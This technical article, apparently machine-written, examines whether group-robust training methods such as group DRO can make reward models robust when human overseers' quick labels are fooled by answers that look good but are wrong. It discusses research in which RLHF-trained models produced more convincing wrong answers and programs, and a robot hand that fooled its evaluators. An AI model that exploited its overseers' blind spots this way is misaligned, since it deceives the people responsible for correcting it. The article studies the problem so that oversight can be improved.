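# Group-robust training for human oversight when misleading cases carry no labels

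## Background: rare groups, shortcuts and training on human approval

Group-robust training is a family of machine-learning methods for improving classifiers that do well on most of their data but badly on some rare part of it. The usual cause is a shortcut, where the classifier relies on a feature, such as the background of a photograph, that accompanies the right answer in most training examples but doesn't determine it. The classifier then fails on examples where that feature suggests the wrong answer. Researchers developed these methods mostly on image and text classification, using datasets in which the rare cases were already marked.

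A similar problem arises when developers train an AI system on human approval. People judge the system's answers, usually quickly, and training pushes the system towards answers that people like. An answer that looks good usually is good, but in rare cases it is not, and the quick judgment can then be wrong. Nobody has marked those cases in advance, because finding them would take the careful checking that quick judgments are meant to avoid.

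### How a classifier learns the background instead of the bird

Standard training minimises average loss. For each training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, a loss function $\ell$ gives a number that is small when the model's prediction agrees with the label and large when the model is confidently wrong. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the mean of these numbers as small as possible:

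$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) gives every example's loss the same weight, $1/n$, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data supplies 1% of the terms in the sum.

The standard demonstration of this problem is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in most of the training data but does not determine it. The two bird types and two background types give four groups, and a group label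 records which group an image belongs to.

| Group | Training images | Share | A guess from the background alone is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |

A classifier that used only the background, not the bird, would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. The background is also easy to learn. Delzer and Bender (2026) write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that deep networks trained with ERM tend to rely on simple cues, such as background textures, over complex ones relevant to the task.

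Results from Sagawa and colleagues show this happening in stages. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, to minimise average loss. After one pass over the data, it classified only 7.1% of the training images in its worst group correctly. After 300 passes, it reached 100% on the training images of every group, including the 240 awkward ones. A large network can memorise 240 images, so fitting them need not force it to rely on the bird. On new images, the fully trained network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

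That second figure is the worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst. A small invented example shows how far it can part from the average. Take 1,000 new images in roughly the Waterbirds proportions, and suppose that a classifier gets these right:

- 725 of 730 landbirds on land
- 211 of 220 waterbirds on water
- 30 of 38 landbirds on water
- 6 of 12 waterbirds on land

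Average accuracy is 972 out of 1,000, or 97.2%. Worst-group accuracy is 6 out of 12, or 50%, which is no better than chance. If the classifier got all twelve waterbirds on land wrong, average accuracy would still be 96.6%, and a developer who looked only at averages would have little reason to worry.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the test data and enough examples from the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues had both because they made the images themselves. They placed each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds in the test set, and weighted the groups by their training shares when they reported average accuracy. Delzer and Bender point out that ordinary test data usually share the skew of the training data, so a model that depends on the shortcut keeps scoring well until it is deployed. They add that group labels are rarely available in practice.

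On the Waterbirds dataset, worst-group accuracy under ERM falls as the correlation between bird and background gets stronger. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that it was 91.9% when the background matched the bird 50% of the time, 73.8% at 95% and 38.4% at 100%. Sagawa and colleagues found 60.0% for nominally the same 95% mix. This gap is a reason not to make much of small differences between papers, since worst-group figures depend on few training images and vary a good deal with the settings.

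Waterbirds is small and artificial, but researchers still use it, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). Models can learn similar shortcuts from text. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are disproportionately common in the contradictions because of how crowd workers wrote them. Sagawa and colleagues trained a language model on MultiNLI, and its accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

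### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers commonly train language models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. People evaluate a model's outputs, developers fit a reward model that imitates those evaluations, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model, called the policy, so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

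The evaluations are usually comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks one. Call the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The reward model gives each response a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, and the Bradley-Terry model of preferences turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability that the annotator prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

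Training maximises the probability of the choices that annotators made. For one comparison the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the two responses score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes strongly to reverse the order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score therefore changes nothing.

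The score itself comes from a language model with a small addition. The network reads the prompt and the response and produces, at the last token, a long list of numbers called the final hidden state, $h(x, y)$. A linear layer (the "head") then takes a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$r_\theta(x, y) = w^\top h(x, y) + b$$

Reward models and image classifiers such as ResNet-50 both end in a linear layer, so a repair that refits only the last layer of a bird classifier can also be tried on a reward model.

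The reward model then steers the policy $\pi$. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Rejection sampling and direct alignment algorithms are simpler. In rejection sampling, developers generate several responses and fine-tune on those that the reward model scores highest. Direct alignment algorithms skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. Training recipes have also grown much longer since the first chatbots,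 and for mathematics and similar tasks developers now often use rewards that a program can check. Developers still use preference reward models as well. For example, the last stage of the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combines checkable rewards with general preference tuning.

A reward model is a classifier trained on average loss, so it can pick up shortcuts just as a bird classifier does. If assertive answers are usually the better ones in the comparison data, assertiveness can become a shortcut like the water background in bird photos, and the rare pairs in which the assertive answer is worse form a minority group. The Bradley-Terry loss also rewards agreement with the annotator's recorded choice, whether or not that choice was right. Casper and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit the difference between what is good and what people evaluate positively. They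 cite an experiment in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only flat renderings of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on a flat image that looks the same as reaching for it.

### Cheap labels, verified labels and the trusted set

The wider problem is scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Casper and colleagues use the term more broadly, for supervising models well with limited resources. The broader sense also fits present systems, because an overseer who could find the truth in a day may have only five minutes.

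*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the ratings people give under time limits from an "oracle" reward, which typically comes from experts without time limits and is too expensive for training at scale. From here on, a cheap label is the overseer's routine judgment of an example, made without expensive checking, and a verified label is a judgment reached through such checking and treated as the truth.

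One of their tasks was to judge whether a computer program solves a stated problem. In a pilot study, people judging such programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The dataset has about 34 tests per problem, written without time pressure. A program that passes the few simple tests but fails the full set is a misleading case, because it looks correct to the overseer but isn't. The other task was to answer questions about passages of some 5,000 words. Evaluators had three minutes per question, while the verified answers came from three to five people with no time limit. Bowman and colleagues, who used the same source of questions, estimated that such a passage ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so a verified label takes at least fifteen times as much of people's time as an evaluator's label.

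Wen and colleagues' main claim, that RLHF itself makes wrong answers more convincing, is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the training setup may explain much of the result. When they corrected the bugs for one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. In their LessWrong post of the same title, they add that they do not question the general point that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. Neither the distinction between cheap and verified labels nor the fact that quick judgments miss errors depends on who is right. On problems that the model failed both before and after RLHF, evaluators approved 29.6% of the wrong programs it had written before RLHF.

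A trusted set is a small collection of examples with verified labels. Training on one departs from sandwiching, the usual experimental design for scalable oversight, in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do. Bowman and colleagues involve experts only at the end of each cycle, to grade the outcome, because they want a technique that will work when no expert can help. Training on a trusted set assumes an easier setting, in which experts can check a few examples and developers are allowed to train on the results.

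Weak-to-strong training replaces the human overseer with a model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on true labels, then had it label fresh examples, and then fine-tuned a much more capable model on those imperfect labels. For comparison they trained the capable model on true labels too, which gives a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

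$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If a supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. GPT-4 typically recovered about that much on language tasks when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, but much less on reward modelling, the task closest to the one at issue here. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses how a spurious feature in the data changes the student's gain.

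Burns and colleagues list group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains on the loss of the currently worst group, among the remedies for known biases. They call their own setting a particularly difficult debiasing problem because the bias is unknown. In an analogy with Waterbirds, how an answer looks corresponds to the background, its quality to the bird, and a misleading case to a waterbird on land. But every waterbird on land in the training set has a correct label and a group label, whereas a misleading case has no group label and its cheap label may be wrong. Can methods built for waterbirds on land help with answers that look right but are wrong, when developers have only a small trusted set instead of group labels?

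## Why misleading cases are not ordinary minority groups

Misleading cases differ from ordinary minority groups first in their labels. The rare images in Waterbirds are labeled correctly, but an overseer's cheap label tends to follow how an answer looks, so it is likely to be wrong when the answer's appearance is misleading.

### Quality and appearance

An answer can be good or bad, and it can look good or bad to the overseer in the time available. These two distinctions give four groups, as bird type and background do in the Waterbirds dataset. The table shows the label each group gets from an overseer who always judges by appearance.

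| | Looks good | Looks bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Is good** | Ordinary case, labelled good (right) | Misleading case, labelled bad (wrong) |
| **Is bad** | Misleading case, labelled good (wrong) | Ordinary case, labelled bad (right) |

In an invented batch of 1,000 answers, 600 are good and look good, 350 are bad and look bad, 40 are bad but look good, and 10 are good but look bad. The last two groups are the misleading cases, so their share, π, is 5%. A model that has learned only how answers look agrees with all 1,000 cheap labels, while a model that has learned actual quality agrees with 950. On the 50 misleading cases, the first model scores 100% against the cheap labels and the second scores 0%. A developer who computed worst-group accuracy from cheap labels would therefore choose the wrong model. On Waterbirds, the same measurement identifies the model that relies on the background, because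 the labels there are true.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a formal account of why feedback follows appearance. They treat the value of an AI system's behaviour as a sum over features that the evaluator cares about. In simplified notation, the true value $G$ and the evaluator's feedback $G_{\text{obs}}$ are

$$G = \sum_k f_k R_k, \qquad G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_k b_k R_k$$

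Here $f_k$ is the degree to which feature $k$ is present, $b_k$ is the degree to which the evaluator believes it is present, and $R_k$ is how much the evaluator values it. Both sums use the same $R_k$, so any error in the feedback comes from differences between $b_k$ and $f_k$. For the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp an object, the feature is "the object is in the hand". Its true level is 0, but the evaluator believes it is 1 and so gives the hand full credit for a grasp.

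Lang and Forré give two reasons why an evaluator's belief can differ from the facts. The evaluator may see only part of what happened, as with the flat images of the hand. Or the evaluator may see everything but lack the skill to judge it, as when someone reads a complete mathematical proof and can't tell whether it is correct. Better cameras would help only with the first problem.

### A group label costs as much as the truth

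Developers could hope to get around bad labels by marking the misleading cases, as the makers of Waterbirds marked the awkward images. With binary labels and an overseer whom appearance always fools, this saves nothing. Write the true label as $y$ and the cheap label as $\tilde{y}$, each either +1 (good) or −1 (bad). Let $m$ be +1 for an ordinary case and −1 for a misleading one. If the overseer is right on every ordinary case and wrong on every misleading one, then

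$$\tilde{y} = m\,y \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad y = m\,\tilde{y}$$

Anyone who has the cheap label and knows whether the case is misleading can work out the true label by keeping or flipping the cheap one, and anyone who has both labels can compare them to tell whether the case is misleading. A method that found misleading cases for less than verification costs would therefore also be a cheaper way to verify, so group labels can't cost less than verified ones.

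Waterbirds is different because a person can see at a glance whether a photograph shows water, and the background doesn't determine what the bird is. Someone who already has correct bird labels can therefore add group labels with little extra work.

The equivalence is exact only under the two conditions stated. If a question has four possible answers, learning that the approved one is wrong still leaves three. And if appearance fools the overseer in only 60% of marked cases, flipping all their labels makes only 60% of them right, so the mark and the overseer's label together no longer determine the right answer. Partial hints can also take much less work to get than verification. A developer might learn, for instance, that answers full of precise but unsourced statistics are misleading more often than others, without learning which of those answers are misleading.

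### When extra weight helps

Suppose a developer could find the misleading cases anyway and gave each one weight λ, with ordinary cases at weight 1. Would training on the cheap labels then favour a model that tracks the truth?

Compare two predictors, one that always gives the true quality of an answer and one that always gives its appearance. Score each by the weighted share of cheap labels it disagrees with. On ordinary cases the two predictors give the same answer, so those cases can't separate them, even if the overseer sometimes slips there. On misleading cases the cheap label is wrong a fraction ε of the time. The truth predictor disagrees with the label in those instances, and the appearance predictor disagrees with it in the remaining $1-\varepsilon$. Finally, let $c$ be the extra cost of learning truth, since quality is usually harder to learn than looks. Leaving out what the two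 have in common, their losses are

$$L_{\text{truth}} = c + \lambda\pi\varepsilon, \qquad L_{\text{appearance}} = \lambda\pi(1-\varepsilon)$$

The truth predictor has the lower loss only if

$$\lambda\pi(1-2\varepsilon) > c$$

Take π = 0.05 and $c$ = 0.08.

| Overseer error rate on misleading cases (ε) | Weight (λ) | Loss of truth predictor | Loss of appearance predictor | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
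| 0 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.050 | Appearance |
| 0 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.200 | Truth |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.140 | 0.140 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.005 | Appearance |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.260 | 0.020 | Appearance |

The first two rows correspond to Waterbirds, where the rare groups have correct labels. At normal weight the shortcut does better because the rare cases are too few to make the harder feature worth learning, and any weight above 1.6 reverses that. The weight needed rises with ε, to 4 at ε = 0.3 and 16 at ε = 0.45. At ε = 0.5 the labels on misleading cases are no better than random, and no weight is enough. Above 0.5, extra weight does harm because most of the labels that gain influence are wrong. At ε = 0.9, for example, raising λ from 1 to 4 doubles the appearance predictor's lead from 0.12 to 0.24.

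This is an illustration, and it leaves out a good deal of real training:

- It counts disagreements, whereas the usual loss functions also penalise confident errors more than hesitant ones.
- It allows only two predictors. A real network can mix truth and appearance, or memorise single examples.
- It treats $c$ as fixed, although the difficulty of learning truth may itself change with the weights.
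- It uses one ε for both kinds of misleading case.
- It doesn't rescale the weights. If they must average 1, the left-hand side is divided by $1-\pi+\lambda\pi$, which turns 0.20 into 0.17 in the second row and leaves the winner unchanged.

The values of π and $c$ are made up, so the exact thresholds mean little, but the sign changes at ε = 0.5 whatever those values are. Verified labels change the calculation because their error rate is close to zero. Experimenters can test the prediction by deliberately mislabelling a minority group.

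### How often appearance fools people

Which side of 0.5 human overseers fall on is an empirical question, and most studies measure something slightly different from ε. They report how often people accept wrong answers, and wrong answers include those that look wrong. If $q$ is the share of wrong answers that look good, and $s$ is how often people accept the others by mistake, then

$$\text{acceptance of wrong answers} = q\,\varepsilon + (1-q)\,s$$

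Here ε covers only bad work that looks good. When $s$ is smaller than ε, the acceptance rate is a lower bound on ε. For example, if half of the wrong answers look good, and people accept 40% of all wrong answers but none from the other half, then ε is 0.8.

To measure ε, a study must judge whether work looks good separately from the evaluator's verdict, for example by checking whether a program passes a few simple tests. If "looks good" meant that most evaluators approve, most labels on bad work that looks good would be wrong by definition.

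Before any reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 41.0% and 46.7% of wrong answers in two versions of the reading task, compared with the 29.6% of wrong programs mentioned earlier. The evaluators had relevant experience and earned more when they judged correctly.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow a solution but mostly could not check it. They showed high-school graduates eight problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Five groups of 25 saw different explanations alongside the answers.

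| What participants saw | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 58.0% | 26.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 54.0% | 25.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 34.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 32.3% |

A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, and rejected fewer right answers than people who saw the answer alone. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points between groups could be due to chance. The overall rate of accepting wrong answers, which was close to one half, is more certain.

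Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among the outputs of an AI judge that rates teaching videos. Experts who checked the outputs caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. More effort may not remove the problem either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always right. In one of their two studies, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the other study, showing people arguments for both possible answers produced no overall gain, but it did improve accuracy where the model was wrong, which fits the result from Palod and colleagues.

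The highest rates come from an experiment designed to mislead. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. When the assistant had been right four times in a row and then argued for a false answer, it persuaded students 96% of the time. The researchers chose the final question because the student felt unsure about it, so 96% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Across all the final questions, the assistant was no more persuasive when it argued for a true answer than when it argued for a false one.

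The same experiments suggest that showing people the correct answers can bring the rate down. Some students had an assistant that was always wrong and saw the correct answer after each conversation. The assistant's success in changing their minds fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Without that feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. The correct answers serve as verified labels, and an overseer who works through thousands of comparisons without such labels has little chance to discover a blind spot.

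Excluding results for the assistant built to mislead, people in these studies accepted or missed about 30% to 58% of errors. If these figures are lower bounds, ε could be above or below 0.5, but values near zero are implausible for hard tasks under time pressure. So a developer can't assume, as one can with Waterbirds, that giving the rare cases more weight will move training in the right direction.

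### Whether training on approval raises the rate

Training on approval can increase the share of misleading cases without making the model more persuasive. If a developer keeps only the answers that look good from the earlier batch of 1,000, 640 remain, of which 40 are bad. The share of bad answers falls from 39% to about 6%, which is why selecting on approval is useful. But the share of misleading cases rises from 5% to 6.25%, and the overseer would approve every bad answer that remains. Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes which answers the model writes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a related process and sets out conditions linking preference data to a tilt in the reward, and then to drift in the model's behaviour.

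It is harder to establish whether ε also rises. Wen and colleagues measured how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs before and after reinforcement learning, using only problems that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
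| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators put at least as much effort into the later outputs as into the earlier ones, and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds against 540). The researchers read the outputs and found changes that may explain why evaluators missed the errors. Wrong answers to reading questions came with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas earlier wrong programs typically failed the first. A model trained on true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

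Chandna and colleagues object that the models saw too little of the text. In the reading task, the reward model saw the question, the two options and the argument but none of the passage. The policy saw so little of the passage that in 86–88% of examples it lacked the information needed to answer. Truth was therefore close to unlearnable, which in the inequality is like setting $c$ so high that no weight could make up for it. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell back to about chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so missing text can't be the whole explanation. They corrected only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

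Wen and colleagues reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long sources, and that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short. This fairly describes some oversight, but it means the reading results are evidence about training with very poor information rather than about RLHF in general. The critique weakens the programming result less. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Training therefore plausibly raises ε, but the size of the increase under ordinary conditions is uncertain.

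### Good work that looks bad, careless slips and real disagreement

Misleading cases include good work that looks bad, such as a correct proof in an unfamiliar style or a right answer that contradicts what the overseer believes. People seem to reject good work less often than they accept bad work. In every condition that Palod and colleagues tested, participants wrongly rejected fewer answers than they wrongly accepted. The experts in *EduPanel* missed 56% of planted errors but objected to 10% of correct outputs.

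The two kinds of misleading case therefore need separate error rates. With subscript 1 for bad work that looks good and 2 for good work that looks bad, the condition becomes

$$\lambda\big[\pi_1(1-2\varepsilon_1) + \pi_2(1-2\varepsilon_2)\big] > c$$

In the batch of 1,000, π₁ is 0.04 and π₂ is 0.01. If ε₁ is 0.9 and ε₂ is 0.3, the bracket is −0.028, so extra weight on both kinds together does harm even though most labels on the second kind are right. Extra weight on the second kind alone could work in principle, but with $c$ at 0.08 it would have to exceed 28. Training a policy on approval also shifts it towards bad work that looks good and away from good work that looks bad, so the second kind may disappear from the data before anyone notices.

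A careless slip does not make a case misleading. An overseer who clicks the wrong button or stops reading can mislabel an answer that looks just as bad as it is, so a wrong label from an overseer is not enough to identify a misleading case. Adding overseers reduces errors from slips. If three overseers each slip 10% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if appearance fools each of them 90% of the time, also independently, the majority is wrong 97.2% of the time, and adding more overseers makes the label worse.

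Figures from Wen and colleagues suggest that shared errors are common. Evaluators' judgements of programs correlated at 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with one another. If their errors were independent, the correlation between two evaluators would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. They agreed much more than that, so something about the programs must have led them to the same mistakes.

In practice, slips aren't purely random either. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes people checking an AI system's annotations of tables of emissions data. They let more errors through when they had to supply a correction for each annotation they marked as wrong. People with a favourable view of AI also let more errors through, while those with a less favourable view made more unnecessary changes but were more accurate overall. These errors fall between slips and misleading cases because they depend on the overseer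 and the set-up as well as the answer.

Disagreement about what is good doesn't fit the table. Suppose one person prefers a blunt medical answer and another prefers a gentle one, and both have read everything and checked every fact. In the notation of Lang and Forré, their beliefs $b_k$ match the facts but their values $R_k$ differ. More checking can't produce a verified label, because there is no hidden fact to find. A practical test is to give both people the full facts and plenty of time. If they then agree, at least one of them had been misled. If they still disagree, the dispute is about values.

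A developer can settle such a case by choosing a standard, and "misleading" then means misleading by that standard. Few people would object to this for a program that must pass a fixed set of tests. But if people who prefer bluntness labelled the trusted set for the medical answer, they would mark every approval of a gentle answer as an error, and training on their labels would impose their preference on everyone else.

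## Group DRO and error upweighting under an overseer's labels

Group DRO and error upweighting both give more weight to examples where a model has high loss, meaning its prediction doesn't match the recorded label. On Waterbirds the recorded label is always right, so a high loss points to a mistake by the model. When an overseer supplied the label, a high loss may instead mean that the overseer made a mistake.

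### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It takes the average loss within each group and minimises the largest of these averages:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and dividing by it removes the effect of group size. Waterbirds on land contribute little to an ordinary average loss, but under group DRO they determine the whole objective whenever their average loss is the highest.

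An earlier algorithm trained at each step on whichever group was currently worst, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They instead give each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1, and solve

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

This has the same solution, because for any fixed set of losses the largest weighted sum puts all the weight on the worst group. But the weights can now move gradually. Training alternates between two steps. One raises the weight of high-loss groups and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

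$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

The other is an ordinary gradient step on the model, in which each example counts in proportion to its group's weight. The constant $\eta$ sets how quickly the group weights respond to the losses. In practice, the algorithm estimates the losses from a few examples at a time, and the extra work adds less than 5% to the running time.

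The table follows the weights of four groups with fixed, invented losses and $\eta$ = 0.5.

| Group's loss | Starting weight | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 1.60 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

In real training, the worst group's loss falls as the model improves on it, and the weight shifts to whichever group now has a higher loss.

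A simpler approach fixes the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. When Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO, fixed weights came close on Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4%. On MultiNLI they reached only 64.8%, against 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training, apparently because they emphasised the rare group too much and the others too little. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that if the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. A neural network's loss is not convex, so such weights may not exist.

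### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

Once a large network has memorised its training data, its training loss is close to zero in every group, including the worst. Group DRO then has little left to correct, even if the network still fails on new examples from the rare group.

Regularisation is any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried a strong penalty on large parameter values, up to 10,000 times the usual setting, and early stopping, which ends training after a few passes over the data. Besides Waterbirds and MultiNLI, they used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Gender is the spurious feature, and blond men are the rare group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data.

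| Dataset | Regularisation | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

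On the image datasets, regularisation alone lowers performance on the worst group. When a model can't fit all the training data, minimising average loss favours the common groups at the expense of the rare one. Group DRO accepts a higher average loss to reduce the loss on the worst group.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test data. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy dropped by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant the developer tunes, so that training puts more weight on small groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

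Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is, but even with regularisation it assumes that the training examples in a group are typical of that group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that this assumption is weakest for the smallest groups. They extend group DRO to protect against limited shifts within each group as well, allowing for larger shifts in smaller groups. A developer who trains on a few dozen known misleading cases would face the same weakness if later answers misled people in other ways.

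### Groups built from cheap labels

In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, the cheap label is wrong on 90% of the bad answers that look good and on 30% of the good answers that look bad. We also assume that the overseer carelessly mislabels 2% of the ordinary cases.

| Kind of answer | Number | Labelled good | Labelled bad | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, looks good | 600 | 588 | 12 | 12 |
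| Bad, looks bad | 350 | 7 | 343 | 7 |
| Bad, looks good | 40 | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| Good, looks bad | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose that group DRO receives these four kinds as its groups but trains on the cheap labels. A model that tracks the truth disagrees with 90% of the labels on bad answers that look good, and that is its worst group. A model that follows appearance does worst on good answers that look bad, where it disagrees with 70% of the labels. Group DRO therefore prefers the model that follows appearance. With error rates ε₁ and ε₂ on the two kinds of misleading case, the truth has the lower worst-group disagreement only if

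$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 < 1$$

This condition does not depend on the share of misleading cases, because group DRO ignores group size. A flexible network could score better than either model by learning the overseer's habits. If it labeled both kinds of misleading case good, its worst-group disagreement would be only 30%.

Nobody would do this in practice, since a developer who had these groups would already know which answers are good. Developers usually build groups by crossing the recorded label with the spurious feature. A developer could do the same with the overseer's labels and a measure of how good an answer looks, such as whether a program passes a few simple tests. The batch then divides as follows.

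| Group | Answers | Of which wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Looks good, labelled good | 624 | 36 |
| Looks bad, labelled bad | 346 | 3 |
| Looks good, labelled bad | 16 | 12 |
| Looks bad, labelled good | 14 | 7 |

A model that follows appearance agrees with every label in the two large groups and with none in the two small ones. Group DRO would therefore put its weight on the 30 answers in the small groups. Of these, 19 are slips and 11 are misleading cases that the overseer judged correctly. The 39 misleading cases with wrong labels are in the large groups and would get no extra weight. If the overseer never slipped and appearance always fooled them, both small groups would be empty.

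Just Train Twice, described below, can select the same 30 answers without a measure of appearance. The effect of weighting them is also easier to work out for that method.

### Weighting the highest losses without groups

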